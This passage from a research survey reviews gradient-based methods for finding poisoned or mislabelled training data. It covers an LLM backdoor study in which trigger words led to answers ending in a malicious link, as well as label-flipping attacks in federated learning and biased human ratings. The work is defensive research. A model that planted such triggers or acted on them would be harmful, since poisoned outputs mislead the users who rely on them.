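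*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts training examples into two clusters by gradient and discards the smaller one. In one test, 10% of the training questions contained trigger words, and the answers to those questions ended with a malicious link. Across the paper's tests, the method found nearly all the poisoned examples with few false alarms. The malicious answers all had the same ending, which probably made their gradients unusually similar. Raters' biases are unlikely to be so uniform.

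The same assumption appears in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) consider attackers who relabel all their examples of one class as another. For these examples, honest participants and attackers push the last layer's outputs for the two classes in opposite directions, so the method clusters participants by the part of their updates that affects those outputs. The researchers assume that attackers are at most half of the participants who hold the affected class, except when each participant has only one class.

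*AntiFLipper* (2025) combines update directions with the accuracy that participants report. On moderately uneven data, with 40% of participants flipping all their labels, it identified every attacker with no false alarms. Classification accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 69.2% for the best competing method.

Such methods could in principle find a minority of biased raters, but they are less effective when honest participants work on different material. In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (2023), 5 of 20 participants relabelled one handwritten digit as another. When all participants had the same mix of digits, four standard defences kept accuracy on that digit between 53% and 60%. When each participant had mostly a few digits, accuracy on that digit fell to 2% or less. A method that tested the updates on a small, clean dataset raised overall accuracy from at most 72% to 88%. Raters who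 specialise in different subjects could cause the same problem.

### Tests on human labels

In *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024), Chhabra, Li and colleagues tested gradient outliers on the human CIFAR labels. They argue that harmful training examples are a small minority, so their gradients should be unusual. They removed 5% of the training images as outliers and retrained the network. Accuracy on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels rose from 82.3% to 84.2%, while the best competing method reached 83.7%. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 57.4% to 61.4%, while the best competing method reached 60.9%.

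These errors are natural, but the experiment is weak evidence for gradient agreement. In all four sets of human labels, the best version of the method used only the gradient's length. The version that looked for outliers using the whole gradient did about as well as the best rivals on three sets and worse on the fourth. The 5% limit also leaves most errors in place when 40% of labels are wrong.

Zeng and colleagues used online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, and these ratings could well contain shared biases. The gradient clusters only modestly matched which religious, ethnic or other identities the comments mentioned, with an agreement of 0.26. Training with these clusters still improved accuracy on the group where the model did worst. But Zeng and colleagues did not check whether any group of ratings was wrong.

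None of these studies clustered the gradients of naturally biased human preferences between chatbot answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for natural biases in such data without using gradients. They measured how often people preferred the answer with features such as extra length or flattery in 2,500 comparisons.
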